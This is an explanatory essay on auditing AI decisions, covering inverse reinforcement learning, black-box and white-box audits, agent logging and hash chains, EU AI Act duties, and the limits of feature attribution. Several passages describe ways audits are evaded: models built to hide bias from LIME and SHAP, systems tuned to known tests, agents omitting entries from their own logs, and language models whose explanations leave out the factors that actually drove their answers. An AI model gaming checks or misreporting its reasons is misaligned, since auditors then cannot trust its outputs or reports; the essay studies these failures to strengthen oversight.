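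*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) drops the assumption that the agent always takes the best action. Its agent also gains from keeping its choices random, so it takes every action some of the time. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward consists of *n* × *k* numbers, but the policy gives only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent probabilities, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one. An agent with 10 states and 3 actions therefore has 30 unknown rewards and 20 independent probabilities, which leaves 10 numbers undetermined. Each choice depends on both the immediate reward and the value of where the action leads, and these cannot be separated by observing the agent in only one environment. Observing it in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, provided the reward is the same in both.

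Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly which rewards could still explain the behaviour of several kinds of agent, even with unlimited data. One kind makes random errors but favours actions with better prospects. Adding *γΦ*(*s′*) − *Φ*(*s*) to the reward for every move from state *s* to state *s′*, where *Φ* can give each state almost any number, doesn't change this agent's behaviour. Along a sequence of moves these additions cancel, apart from an amount that depends on the starting state, so they don't affect which action is best.

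This is harmless if someone only wants to find the best policy in the same environment, but it can be disastrous in a different one. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can fit all the old behaviour and still have any expected value wherever the new environment works differently. Their proof lets the reward depend on the state the agent reaches as well as on its action. A goal inferred from a lender's decisions in good times might therefore fit every one of them and still not help an auditor predict what the system would do in a recession.

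All these results assume that the observer knows how good the agent is at pursuing its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, removed that assumption. They write *p*(*R*) = *π*, where *p* is a "planner" that turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees only *π*, and any reward at all will fit if it comes with the right planner. At least three absurd explanations are always available:

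- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed policy regardless.
- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it did, and its planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it did, and its planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily reveal its goal. A system that refuses risky loans could be trying to protect the bank and doing it well, or trying to ruin the bank and getting every decision wrong.

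Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. In any reasonable programming language, the absurd explanations are close to the simplest available, and reversing both the goal and the planner barely changes the length. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones.

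Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences. An auditor of an AI system has somewhat more to go on, because the developer can disclose what it rewarded in training, though the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun shows that a system may learn to pursue something else. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Auditors rely on similar assumptions and should state them. The causal test of intention also assumes that the system is good at finding the best policy.

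Many audits can avoid this difficulty because they don't need to know the system's goal. For example, an auditor can test whether a different postcode would have changed a decision by rerunning the system with that postcode, without assuming anything about the system's goal or how rational it is.

### The case for judging by results

People who are refused loans because of where they live suffer the same harm whether the bank's concern was flood risk or their ethnicity. An auditor can measure that harm directly by comparing refusal rates. The comparison can cover every decision in the log with little effort, and it does not rely on the system's explanations of its decisions.

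Paired-application audits strengthen the method. The auditor submits two applications that match except for one detail, such as a name that suggests a particular ethnic group, and compares the responses. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment of this type. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs and assigned the names at random. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more calls than those with Black-sounding names. The researchers had no access to the employers' reasons, and an employer's sincere denial of bias would not have changed the result.

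*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites an audit that relied on existing records. The news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported bias against defendants of colour. The company that sold COMPAS disputed this, arguing that the scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Knowing the system's reasons or collecting more results would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which measure of fairness to apply.

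*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) makes a broader case for black-box access, which lets an auditor choose inputs and see the outputs. Companies don't have to hand over their code or data. The same test works on different systems and still works after a developer changes how it trains a model. Auditors can also run it before a system is in use, when there is no log of real decisions to review. Whatever they find is definitely something the system did, whereas evidence from other forms of access is less conclusive.

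Since a language model's answers vary, one pair of applications proves little. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test that, like a court, starts from a presumption and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Suppose an auditor presumes that postcodes make no difference and submits 50 matched pairs, each with one listed and one unlisted postcode. Both applications get the same answer in 38 pairs. The answers differ in the other 12, and in 11 of those the applicant from the listed postcode is refused. If postcodes made no difference, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss, and the chance that 11 or more would go against the listed postcode is 13 in 4,096, or about 0.3 per cent. The auditor must decide in advance how small that chance has to be to overturn the presumption, which determines how often a blameless system would fail the audit.

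Some laws require auditors to check only results. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools before their first use and every year afterwards. Cen and Alur describe the audit as a test for disparate impact.

Results also have gaps. A lender's log shows whether approved applicants repaid, but not whether refused applicants would have. An auditor can therefore count the applicants refused under a rule much more easily than those refused wrongly.

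### How much access does an auditor need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than choose inputs and read outputs. They also need white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings and retrain it, and "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

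Their main objection is that the auditor can't try every input. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions allows more than a billion different applications. A system that behaved normally except towards people who worked for one employer would pass almost any set of tests. Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule out others.

Casper and colleagues add that test results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thought to use. A developer who knows the tests can adjust a system's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place. Outputs also don't show which component produced them, so an auditor might blame the model for a refusal that came from a separate filter.

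An auditor may want to know whether a model flatters its users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can only try examples and see whether the answers shift. White-box access could also let the auditor check whether the model's internal state carries any information about the user's politics. If it carried none, that would be stronger evidence that the model won't treat conservatives and liberals differently.

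The argument made by Casper and colleagues is strong against claims that a system has no serious faults. It has less force when the auditor wants to show that a fault exists, because a well-run paired test can do that without access to the system's internals. Much of the paper's evidence also concerns finding hidden weaknesses and dangerous abilities rather than explaining a particular decision. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody has yet thoroughly analyzed large models.

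Later work has mostly treated black-box access as a starting point. Cen and Alur call it the minimum and accept that it is sometimes insufficient, since it cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. In such cases they would add specific information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. They think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. Diakopoulos would base the level of access on the question the audit has to answer. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether retraining could remove a model's safeguards benefits from having the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

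It seems better to give auditors the access that suits their question, which for the postcode list probably means documents rather than weights. Casper and colleagues point out that datasets and training details can help trace a problem to a deliberate choice. A memo about flood claims, or one about keeping certain people out, would be better evidence of the list's purpose than the model's internals.

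The table sets out what an auditor of the lending system could establish from each kind of evidence.

| Question | Log of past decisions | Test applications |
|---|---|---|
| Did people from listed postcodes get more refusals? | Yes, for every logged decision | Only for the invented applicants |
| Did the postcode make a difference? | Only if similar applicants happen to differ in postcode | Yes, for the kinds of case tested |
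| Does the system follow the bank's published rule? | A breach may show up, but the log may lack the cases that matter | A breach may show up, but untested cases stay open |
| Is there any group that it treats unfairly? | It may reveal one, but cannot rule out others | They may reveal one, but cannot rule out others |
| Why does the system use postcodes? | No | Rarely, and not if it applies a fixed list |

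Results alone can therefore be enough for a disparate-impact audit, or for showing a refused applicant that her postcode counted against her. A disparate-treatment claim about the list would also need evidence of how the list came about.

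## What must be recorded before reasons can be traced?

To rerun a decision with one detail changed, an auditor has to know exactly what the system received the first time. That depends on what the company saved while the agent was working, because documents, prices and model versions may have changed by the time of the audit.

Suppose a customer buys a £180 coffee machine from an online shop. After 41 days, she writes that it leaks, asks for her money back and threatens to post a bad review if she doesn't get it. The shop accepts ordinary returns for 30 days and returns of faulty goods for 90. Its AI support agent reads her message, looks up the order, retrieves the returns policy and refunds her. The policy allowed the refund, but the agent may have paid because of the leak or because of the threat. The shop would want to know which, since other customers could make the same threat when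 their machines work.

### From instruction to payment

The table lists what the shop would have to save at each step.

| Step | What to save | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who allowed the agent to pay refunds, when, and up to what amount | Check the payment against its delegated purpose |
| Model | The exact version, its standing instructions and its settings | Rerun the same system |
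| Context | The complete text the model received, including order history and notes from earlier conversations | Remove one item, such as the threat, and keep the rest |
| Retrieval | Each document the agent fetched, in the version it fetched | Confirm that the policy allowed 90 days at the time |
| Options | The choices the software offered, and any others the model wrote down | See whether the agent could have sent a replacement |
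| Policy checks | Each rule, the values tested, the result and the program that ran the check | Separate the result of ordinary code from the model's opinion |
| Tool call | The amount, the recipient and any human approval | See what the agent tried to do |
| Result | The payment provider's reply | See what actually happened |

The complete context is the most important thing to record for tracing reasons. A summary such as "customer reports leak, day 41" would omit the threat, and an auditor who read only the summary would have no reason to test whether the threat affected the decision. Recording only a link to the returns policy is also risky, because the shop may edit the page later.

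Records of the options a model considered are bound to be incomplete, since a model can consider an alternative without writing it down. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft format for agent logs, includes a field for the number of alternatives an agent considered. Its sample record for a £500 payment gives this number as two but has no field for what the alternatives were.

A record of the refund, written just before the payment, might look like this:

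```
record          5 of 7, written before the action
time            2026-04-12 14:03:07 UTC
recorded by     payment gateway
authorised by   head of customer service, limit £200
model           version 4.2, settings file 31
context         saved copy C-8841
documents       returns policy, version 9
options         refund, replace, refer to staff
policy check    faulty goods, day 41 of 90: passed
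tool call       refund £180 to original card
stated reason   machine leaks, so the 90-day rule applies
expected        £180 paid, order closed
previous hash   7be2...
```

The payment gateway, a program between the agent and the payment provider, can confirm the time, the amount and that the agent sent this text, but not the stated reason, which it only copied. Even the policy check depends partly on the model, because ordinary code can count 41 days but the model classified the customer's message as describing a fault.

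### Linking actions, reasoning and approvals

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging program that sorts this material into three streams. Operational records cover the agent's function calls, with their arguments, results and timing. Cognitive records cover exchanges with the language model, including any plan or reasoning in its replies. Contextual records cover traffic with outside systems such as databases, files and websites. In the refund case, the call to the payment function is operational, the model's sentence about the leak is cognitive, and the order lookup is contextual. Shared identifiers and timestamps let an auditor recombine the streams and see that the model wrote about the leak after the lookup and before the payment.

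The program collects the reasoning by searching each reply for a marked section or a named field such as "plan" and copying it into the log. If a reply has neither, the program has no reasoning to copy. Parts of the log hold only summaries and excerpts, so the shop would have to save the complete texts before it could rerun a decision.

AlSayyad and colleagues describe the reasoning in their logs as causally linked to the actions, but the identifiers show only the order of events and which call took place inside which. The sentence about the leak could come just before the payment without having affected it. The paper also reports no experiment on whether the logs help anyone diagnose a failure.

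*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording from much earlier, starting with the choice of a base model and continuing through training, evaluation, release and every later configuration change. The design has three layers. Small programs capture events from the tools a company already uses, a store keeps the events in sequence and accepts only additions, and an interface lets auditors search and verify them. People also enter their own decisions in the trail, such as approving a release or waiving a normal control, and state who made each decision, why, and what it covers.

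In the refund case, if a manager had added "protect our review score" to the agent's instructions in late March, the trail would show who did it and on what grounds. That would give the auditor a strong lead and a reason to rerun the refund with the old instructions. The shop probably rents its model from another company, and the design allows for this by letting the supplier publish signed references to its own records, with a few harmless details, and keep the rest confidential.

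Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version to show that companies could add such a trail with few changes to their software. They say that a trail records the sequence of events but doesn't explain what caused them. In one of their scenarios, a bank's mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. The trail shows which version, prompts and approvals were in force that day, but the bank still has to investigate why this customer got bad advice.

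### Diagnosing failed runs

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, tested how far execution traces help to explain an agent's failures. They gave 50 airline customer service tasks, such as rebooking and cancelling flights, to an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini, and 33 web research tasks to one running on GPT-4.1. GPT-5 then checked every trace for breaches of six rules, without being told whether the task had succeeded, and flagged any it found. The table gives the share of failed and successful airline runs that received each flag.

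| Problem flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the facts | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Actions did not fit the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Did not keep to a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Did not notice or recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

Losing track of the facts was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Agents flagged for it succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for agents without the flag. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents made minor errors while attempting harder steps. Only two of the 33 runs on web tasks succeeded, too few for a useful comparison.

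The airline figures are rough. GPT-5 flagged only 16 runs for losing track of the facts, and the percentages imply 19 failures and 31 successes, whereas the paper counts 22 and 28. The abstract describes the problem as reducing the chance of success by 49 per cent, which is the 36-point gap in relative terms, but the design shows only a correlation, as Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. They report no check of GPT-5's flags against human judgement, which matters because *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading models were unreliable at finding and diagnosing failures in traces.

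Still, the study supports saving the result of every tool call. Suppose the order database had returned 41 days and the support agent had then treated the order as 14 days old. A reader could find that contradiction, and the step where it arose, only if the log held both the database's result and the agent's later statement. But this kind of diagnosis is for finding errors, and the agent might have refunded the coffee machine because of the threat without making an error.

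### Reasons declared before an action

A field for reasons is more useful if the agent has to fill it in before it acts. The shop can build this into its tools, so that the payment function would reject any call without an amount, a written reason and a type of action. The type would come from a short fixed list, such as gathering information, changing something, testing a belief, checking finished work or undoing an earlier step. An agent might look up the same order twice, first to learn whether a refund is due and later to check that it went through. The commands would be identical in an execution trace, but their declared types would differ.

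Simple software can compare a call's declared type with what the call would do. If the agent labels a call "gathering information" and the call would pay out £180, the gateway can block it without interpreting the returns policy. The shop can also require the agent to state the result it expects, here "£180 paid, order closed", and compare that with the payment provider's reply.

Suppose the provider reports that it paid £360. The mismatch shows an error in the agent's account of its own action. The agent may have misread the order, the payment tool may have a fault, or the declaration may have been misleading. An auditor would have to investigate further to find the cause, but would know which step to examine.

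A match is weaker evidence. An agent that wanted to avoid a bad review would also expect the customer to receive £180, and it could give the leak as its reason. Because both explanations predict the same payment, the auditor cannot use the payment to tell them apart. The auditor would need to rerun the case with the threat removed, and again with the threat kept but the leak replaced by a change of mind. Declaring the reason first does stop the agent from tailoring it to the result, as it could in an explanation written afterwards.

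Requiring a reason also adds text to every call, and writing the reason might change what the agent does next, so any rerun should keep the reason field.

Sharif's draft also requires the logging software to record a refusal, or a referral to a human, before the agent goes any further. In systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the software must also write a record before any payment, and then a second one with the result. A log written only after the payment cannot show that a policy check took place in time to stop it.

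### Protecting the record with a hash chain

Nobody can rely on a declared reason if someone could have rewritten it after the customer complained. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing a single character gives a completely different code, and finding other data with the same code is not feasible in practice. In Sharif's draft, the software that writes the log follows these steps:

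1. It takes the whole of the previous record.
2. It puts the record into a standard form, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes.
3. It computes the hash with a standard method called SHA-256, which gives 64 characters.
4. It stores that hash in the new record.

For record *N*, the stored value is

previous hash(*N*) = SHA-256(standard form of record *N* − 1)

To verify the log, an auditor recomputes each record's hash and compares it with the hash stored in the next record. Suppose an employee changes the stated reason in record 5 from "threat of bad review" to "machine leaks". The hash of record 5 no longer matches the one stored in record 6. The employee could update record 6, but that would change its own hash, which would then no longer match the one stored in record 7.

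Someone who controls the entire log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash, leaving no broken link. The draft therefore allows digital signatures and recommends keeping each session's final hash in a separate store that accepts only additions. The draft, dated 19 August 2026, is a single author's work in progress, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not adopted it as a standard.

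An intact chain shows only that nobody changed the record after it was written. If the agent gave a false reason at 14:03, the chain preserves the false reason. The draft acknowledges that an agent that writes its own log can also leave things out, so it recommends that a separate component write the log in systems with stronger identity checks. The IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, has the log's operator sign each entry with a key that the agent does not hold. This makes it much harder for the agent to forge or suppress a payment record, but it does less to make the stated reason reliable, because the separate component can only copy what the model wrote.

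Sharif's format would not preserve that text anyway. It forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, and its optional reasoning field holds only a hash. An auditor could use the hash to confirm that a saved copy of the reasoning was the original, but could not recover the text from the hash if the shop had thrown it away.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the text of the automatic logging duty for high-risk systems. As well as helping to spot risks and monitor the system in operation, the logs must help to identify substantial modifications and support the provider's monitoring after sale. The article gives a minimum list of contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include:

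- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

This list does not mention reasons either.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both articles cover how long companies keep the logs, but neither requires the logs to include reasons. The Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions is a separate provision.

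None of these duties applies yet. After a postponement in 2026, the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Sharif's draft still gives the old date of August 2026, and its compliance table wrongly applies the biometric list to every high-risk system. A company should therefore check the Act itself before relying on a claim that a log format complies.

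*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading of Article 12, under which recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. On that reading, a bank would have to record how a loan officer and an agent divided a case between them. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the shop would be keeping detailed records by choice.

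### Storage, privacy and retention

Sharif estimates that a year of logs from an agent producing 10,000 records a day would take up 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes before compression. Those records contain hashes instead of the underlying text, and saving complete contexts takes far more space. If the shop handled 1,000 refunds a day and kept 500 kilobytes of text for each, it would accumulate about 180 gigabytes a year. It could reduce this by storing each version of the returns policy once and referring to it from every record. Reading the material probably costs more than storing it, and Ojewale and colleagues expect auditors of busy systems to need software that can search and summarise millions of records.

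Privacy is harder to manage, because the material most useful for tracing reasons is often the most personal. The customer's message might mention her health or her finances, and the order history shows where she lives. Hashing doesn't reliably protect short entries such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number until one matches. It seems better to keep the full texts in a separate store with restricted access, as Sharif suggests for companies that need them, and to log every visit to it. Ojewale and colleagues also warn against using audit logs to justify surveillance of workers or users.

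A customer may have the right to make the shop erase her data. In Sharif's scheme, the shop then replaces the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the original's identity, time and hash but none of its contents. An auditor can still check the rest of the chain but can no longer rerun her refund decision with the threat removed. A short retention period can have the same effect. If the shop deletes the texts after six months and a dispute arises in the eighth, the auditor may have only the outcome to examine.

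### Why a rerun may differ

Saving everything in the first table still doesn't guarantee that the agent will make the same decision again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and small differences in how the hardware processes a request can change the output even when the operator turns the randomness down. The supplier may have withdrawn the model version. The order database now lists the coffee machine as refunded, so an agent that queries it again would be deciding a different case. The auditor should instead give the agent the saved replies from each tool, which also avoids paying the customer twice. But if the agent makes a new query during the rerun, there will be no saved reply to give it. Each set of records in the IETF's *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (2026), also a draft, includes a report of where a replay departed from the original.

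Because of this variation, the auditor has to compare rates. Suppose the agent pays the refund in 18 of 20 reruns of the original case, but in only 7 of 20 when the auditor removes the threat. The threat clearly influences decisions of this kind, but whether it caused the payment on 12 April is less certain, since the agent sometimes pays without it. If these rates are accurate and the threat never makes a refund less likely, it caused about 11 of every 18 refunds in the original conditions, so the probability that it caused this customer's refund is about 61 per cent.

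## What can a list of recorded factors prove?

Companies often offer a list of the factors behind a decision, which is quicker than rerunning the decision dozens of times. A lender's record of a refused loan might read "missed payment 0.5, high debt 0.5, postcode 0.0". Each entry is a recorded factor, an item that somebody logged or reported as having entered into a decision, with or without a weight. A reader could interpret "missed payment" in four ways, and each needs different evidence.

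| Claim about the missed payment | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It was available to the system | The saved input contains it |
| The system considered it | Changing it alters the result for at least some applicants |
| It changed this decision | The system approves the same applicant without it |
| It was the purpose of the decision | Documents and tests reveal what the lender or the system was trying to achieve |

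Evidence for one row does not establish the row below it. A credit file can hold hundreds of entries that a model never uses. A model can use a missed payment in its calculation even though the applicant's debts alone would have led to a refusal. A missed payment that did change the decision could still serve more than one purpose, as the list of postcodes could. Weights add to the confusion, because a figure like 0.5 looks like a measurement of how much the factor mattered.

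### Two rules with the same scores

Weights like these usually come from feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs and gives each a share of the credit. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it serves to divide a team's winnings among the players. The method starts from a baseline, such as a typical applicant, and swaps in the real applicant's details one at a time. It notes how much each detail changes the output and averages over every possible order:

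*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *φ<sub>i</sub>* is the score of input *i*, *n* is the number of inputs, and *S* runs through every set of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the output when the inputs in *S* come from the applicant and the rest come from the baseline. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of them.

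Suppose an applicant has two flaws, a missed payment and high debt. One lender refuses anyone with either flaw, and another refuses only people with both. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the baseline is an applicant with neither flaw.

| Details taken from the applicant | Refuse if either flaw | Refuse only if both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 1 | 0 |
| High debt | 1 | 0 |
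| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs there are two orderings, so each difference gets a weight of one half. The score of the missed payment is

- either flaw: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5
- both flaws: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

High debt also gets 0.5 under each rule, by the same calculation. The two lenders would therefore record identical factors with identical weights. But if the applicant pays off her debt, the lender that refuses only applicants with both flaws will approve her, while the other will still refuse her because of the missed payment. Under the either-flaw rule, only removing both flaws would have changed the decision.

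SHAP is working as designed here. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley scores satisfy three conditions together: the scores add up to the model's output, an absent input gets no credit, and an input never loses credit when its contribution grows. None of these conditions concerns what would happen if the applicant repaired a flaw, so it is a mistake to read a share of credit as an answer to that question.

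### How the scores depend on the analyst's choices

A different baseline can change the scores. For the lender that refuses only people with both flaws, the baseline could be someone with a missed payment but low debt. High debt would then score 1 and the missed payment 0, because the applicant and the baseline both have a missed payment. Yet clearing the missed payment would still reverse the refusal.

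*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey with a checklist for reporting results, treats this as correct behaviour, since different baselines answer different questions. It faults researchers who do not state the baseline or who present one result as the only true one. It cites earlier work in which two baselines, applied to the same model and case, gave most inputs scores of opposite sign. By that standard, a log entry such as "missed payment 0.5" is incomplete unless the lender also records the baseline.

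Some attribution methods have a baseline built in, which makes it easy to overlook. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) compared several methods on Lorenz-63, a small set of equations that produces chaotic behaviour. Two variants of one method had a correlation of 0.95 with a simpler method, but a third variant reached only 0.68. An analyst's results may therefore depend on which method they use out of habit.

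Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the expected output given the details in *S*. They then suggest treating the inputs as independent to make the calculation easier. When inputs are correlated, these two versions can give different results for an input that the model never uses.

Suppose 30 per cent of applicants have both high debt and a listed postcode, and the rest have neither, as in the lending log discussed earlier. The model refuses everyone with high debt and does not use postcodes. For a refused applicant, the version that assumes independence gives debt a score of 0.7 and the postcode 0. The version that uses expectations gives each input 0.35, because the postcode shows whether the applicant has high debt. Both pairs of scores add up to 0.7, the difference between this refusal, counted as 1, and the average refusal rate of 0.3.

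An auditor who saw 0.35 beside the postcode might accuse the lender of using it, when the figure reflects only who lives where. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that "the Shapley value" is underdetermined unless *v* is defined. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), another survey, also finds that the choice of *v* substantially affects the scores. The version that assumes independence is better for auditing which inputs the model used, because it gives unused inputs a score of zero.

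That version has its own weakness, because it tests combinations of details that no real applicant has. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that the owner of a biased model could exploit this. They built models that discriminated by race or sex on real people's data but not on the artificial cases that such methods generate, so the explanations did not reveal the bias. LIME is an older method that fits a simple model to a complex one's outputs near a single case. The same trick could defeat an auditor's own test applications, so these should resemble real ones.

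In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found that a lender could get a similar result without changing its model. They took a model that predicts income from US census data and explained its result for one person. Age ranked first in importance. When they grouped ages into 12 equal ranges for the explanation, without changing the model or the SHAP software, age fell to fifth. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race almost to nothing. Analysts routinely group ages and merge small categories, so an auditor would struggle to tell whether a lender had done so to hide a factor.

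Retraining a model can also reorder the list. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a credit model that uses two closely correlated inputs, income and the ratio of debt to income. If the lender retrains the model on the same data with a different random starting point, the most important factor can switch from one to the other. They report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models, which brings such reversals below 1 per cent and shows interchangeable inputs as tied.

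The averaged ranking is useful for describing what models tend to learn from a dataset. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because the lender used only one of the 25 models to decide her case. The auditor needs that model, even if another training run would have relied on a different factor.

### When attribution is no better than guessing

Attribution can fail even when nobody has tampered with anything. Suppose a credit model estimates risk from the debt ratio alone. The attribution scores must add up to the difference between an applicant's estimated risk and the average, so the debt ratio, as the only input, gets the whole difference. If her risk and the average are both 0.6, the debt ratio gets a score of zero. But the estimated risk could be rising steeply, falling or flat at her level of debt. The score depends on the model's behaviour across all the baseline applicants, whereas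 she wants to know what would happen if her own debt were slightly lower.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy two conditions, which SHAP does. The scores must add up to the difference from the baseline, and if a model simply sums separate effects, each input's score must depend on its own effect alone. Suppose someone uses only these scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has near a particular case. If the model could be any reasonably flexible neural network, then

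specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the test detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Both figures are for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin does equally well, with 0.5 for each.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP did little better than chance in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

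The theorem does not apply to every model. Most attribution methods correctly describe a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. For more flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then querying the model repeatedly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5 per cent can shift the output by 1 per cent, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five random queries would detect such an effect about 92 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. If ten inputs may vary together, the test takes roughly 20,000 queries, which require little computation for a small credit model but a lot for an agent that runs on a language model.

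Agents add a further difficulty because their results come from a series of steps. Chaduvula and colleagues found that SHAP and LIME gave stable rankings on an ordinary classification task, with a correlation of 0.86. For agents, the same methods could indicate which kinds of behaviour went with success across many runs, but could not reliably locate what went wrong in a particular run.

Factor lists may also affect the people who review decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with either one of eight versions of Shapley scores or no explanation. Over 3,735 reviews, no version made their decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. An auditor should therefore be careful about giving a human approval extra weight because the reviewer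 saw a list of factors.

### Do language models name the factors that moved them?

A language model can write its own list of factors. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found that faithfulness depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task, and concluded that people should not trust such explanations in general. Two studies from 2025 measured in more detail how closely stated factors matched actual ones, and one had considerably more encouraging results than the other.

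*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) begins with two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. In 100 trials, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. The researchers then swapped the applicants' genders and kept everything else the same. The model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

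To measure this systematically, they had a second language model list the concepts in each question, such as the applicants' ages or a patient's symptoms, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answered each version 50 times. The researchers could then compare two quantities for every concept:

faithfulness = correlation(effect on the answers, how often explanations cite it)

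A score of 1 means the explanations cited concepts in proportion to their effects, and 0 means there was no relationship. The table gives the scores for 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90 per cent credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
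| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models means little. Results on individual questions are more informative. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect.

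In one case, the explanations left out a factor that the developer may well have wanted the model to respond to. The question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always replied that it could not tell, and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, it frequently chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently made the model more cautious, probably because of its safety training. An auditor who relied on the explanations would have missed this effect.

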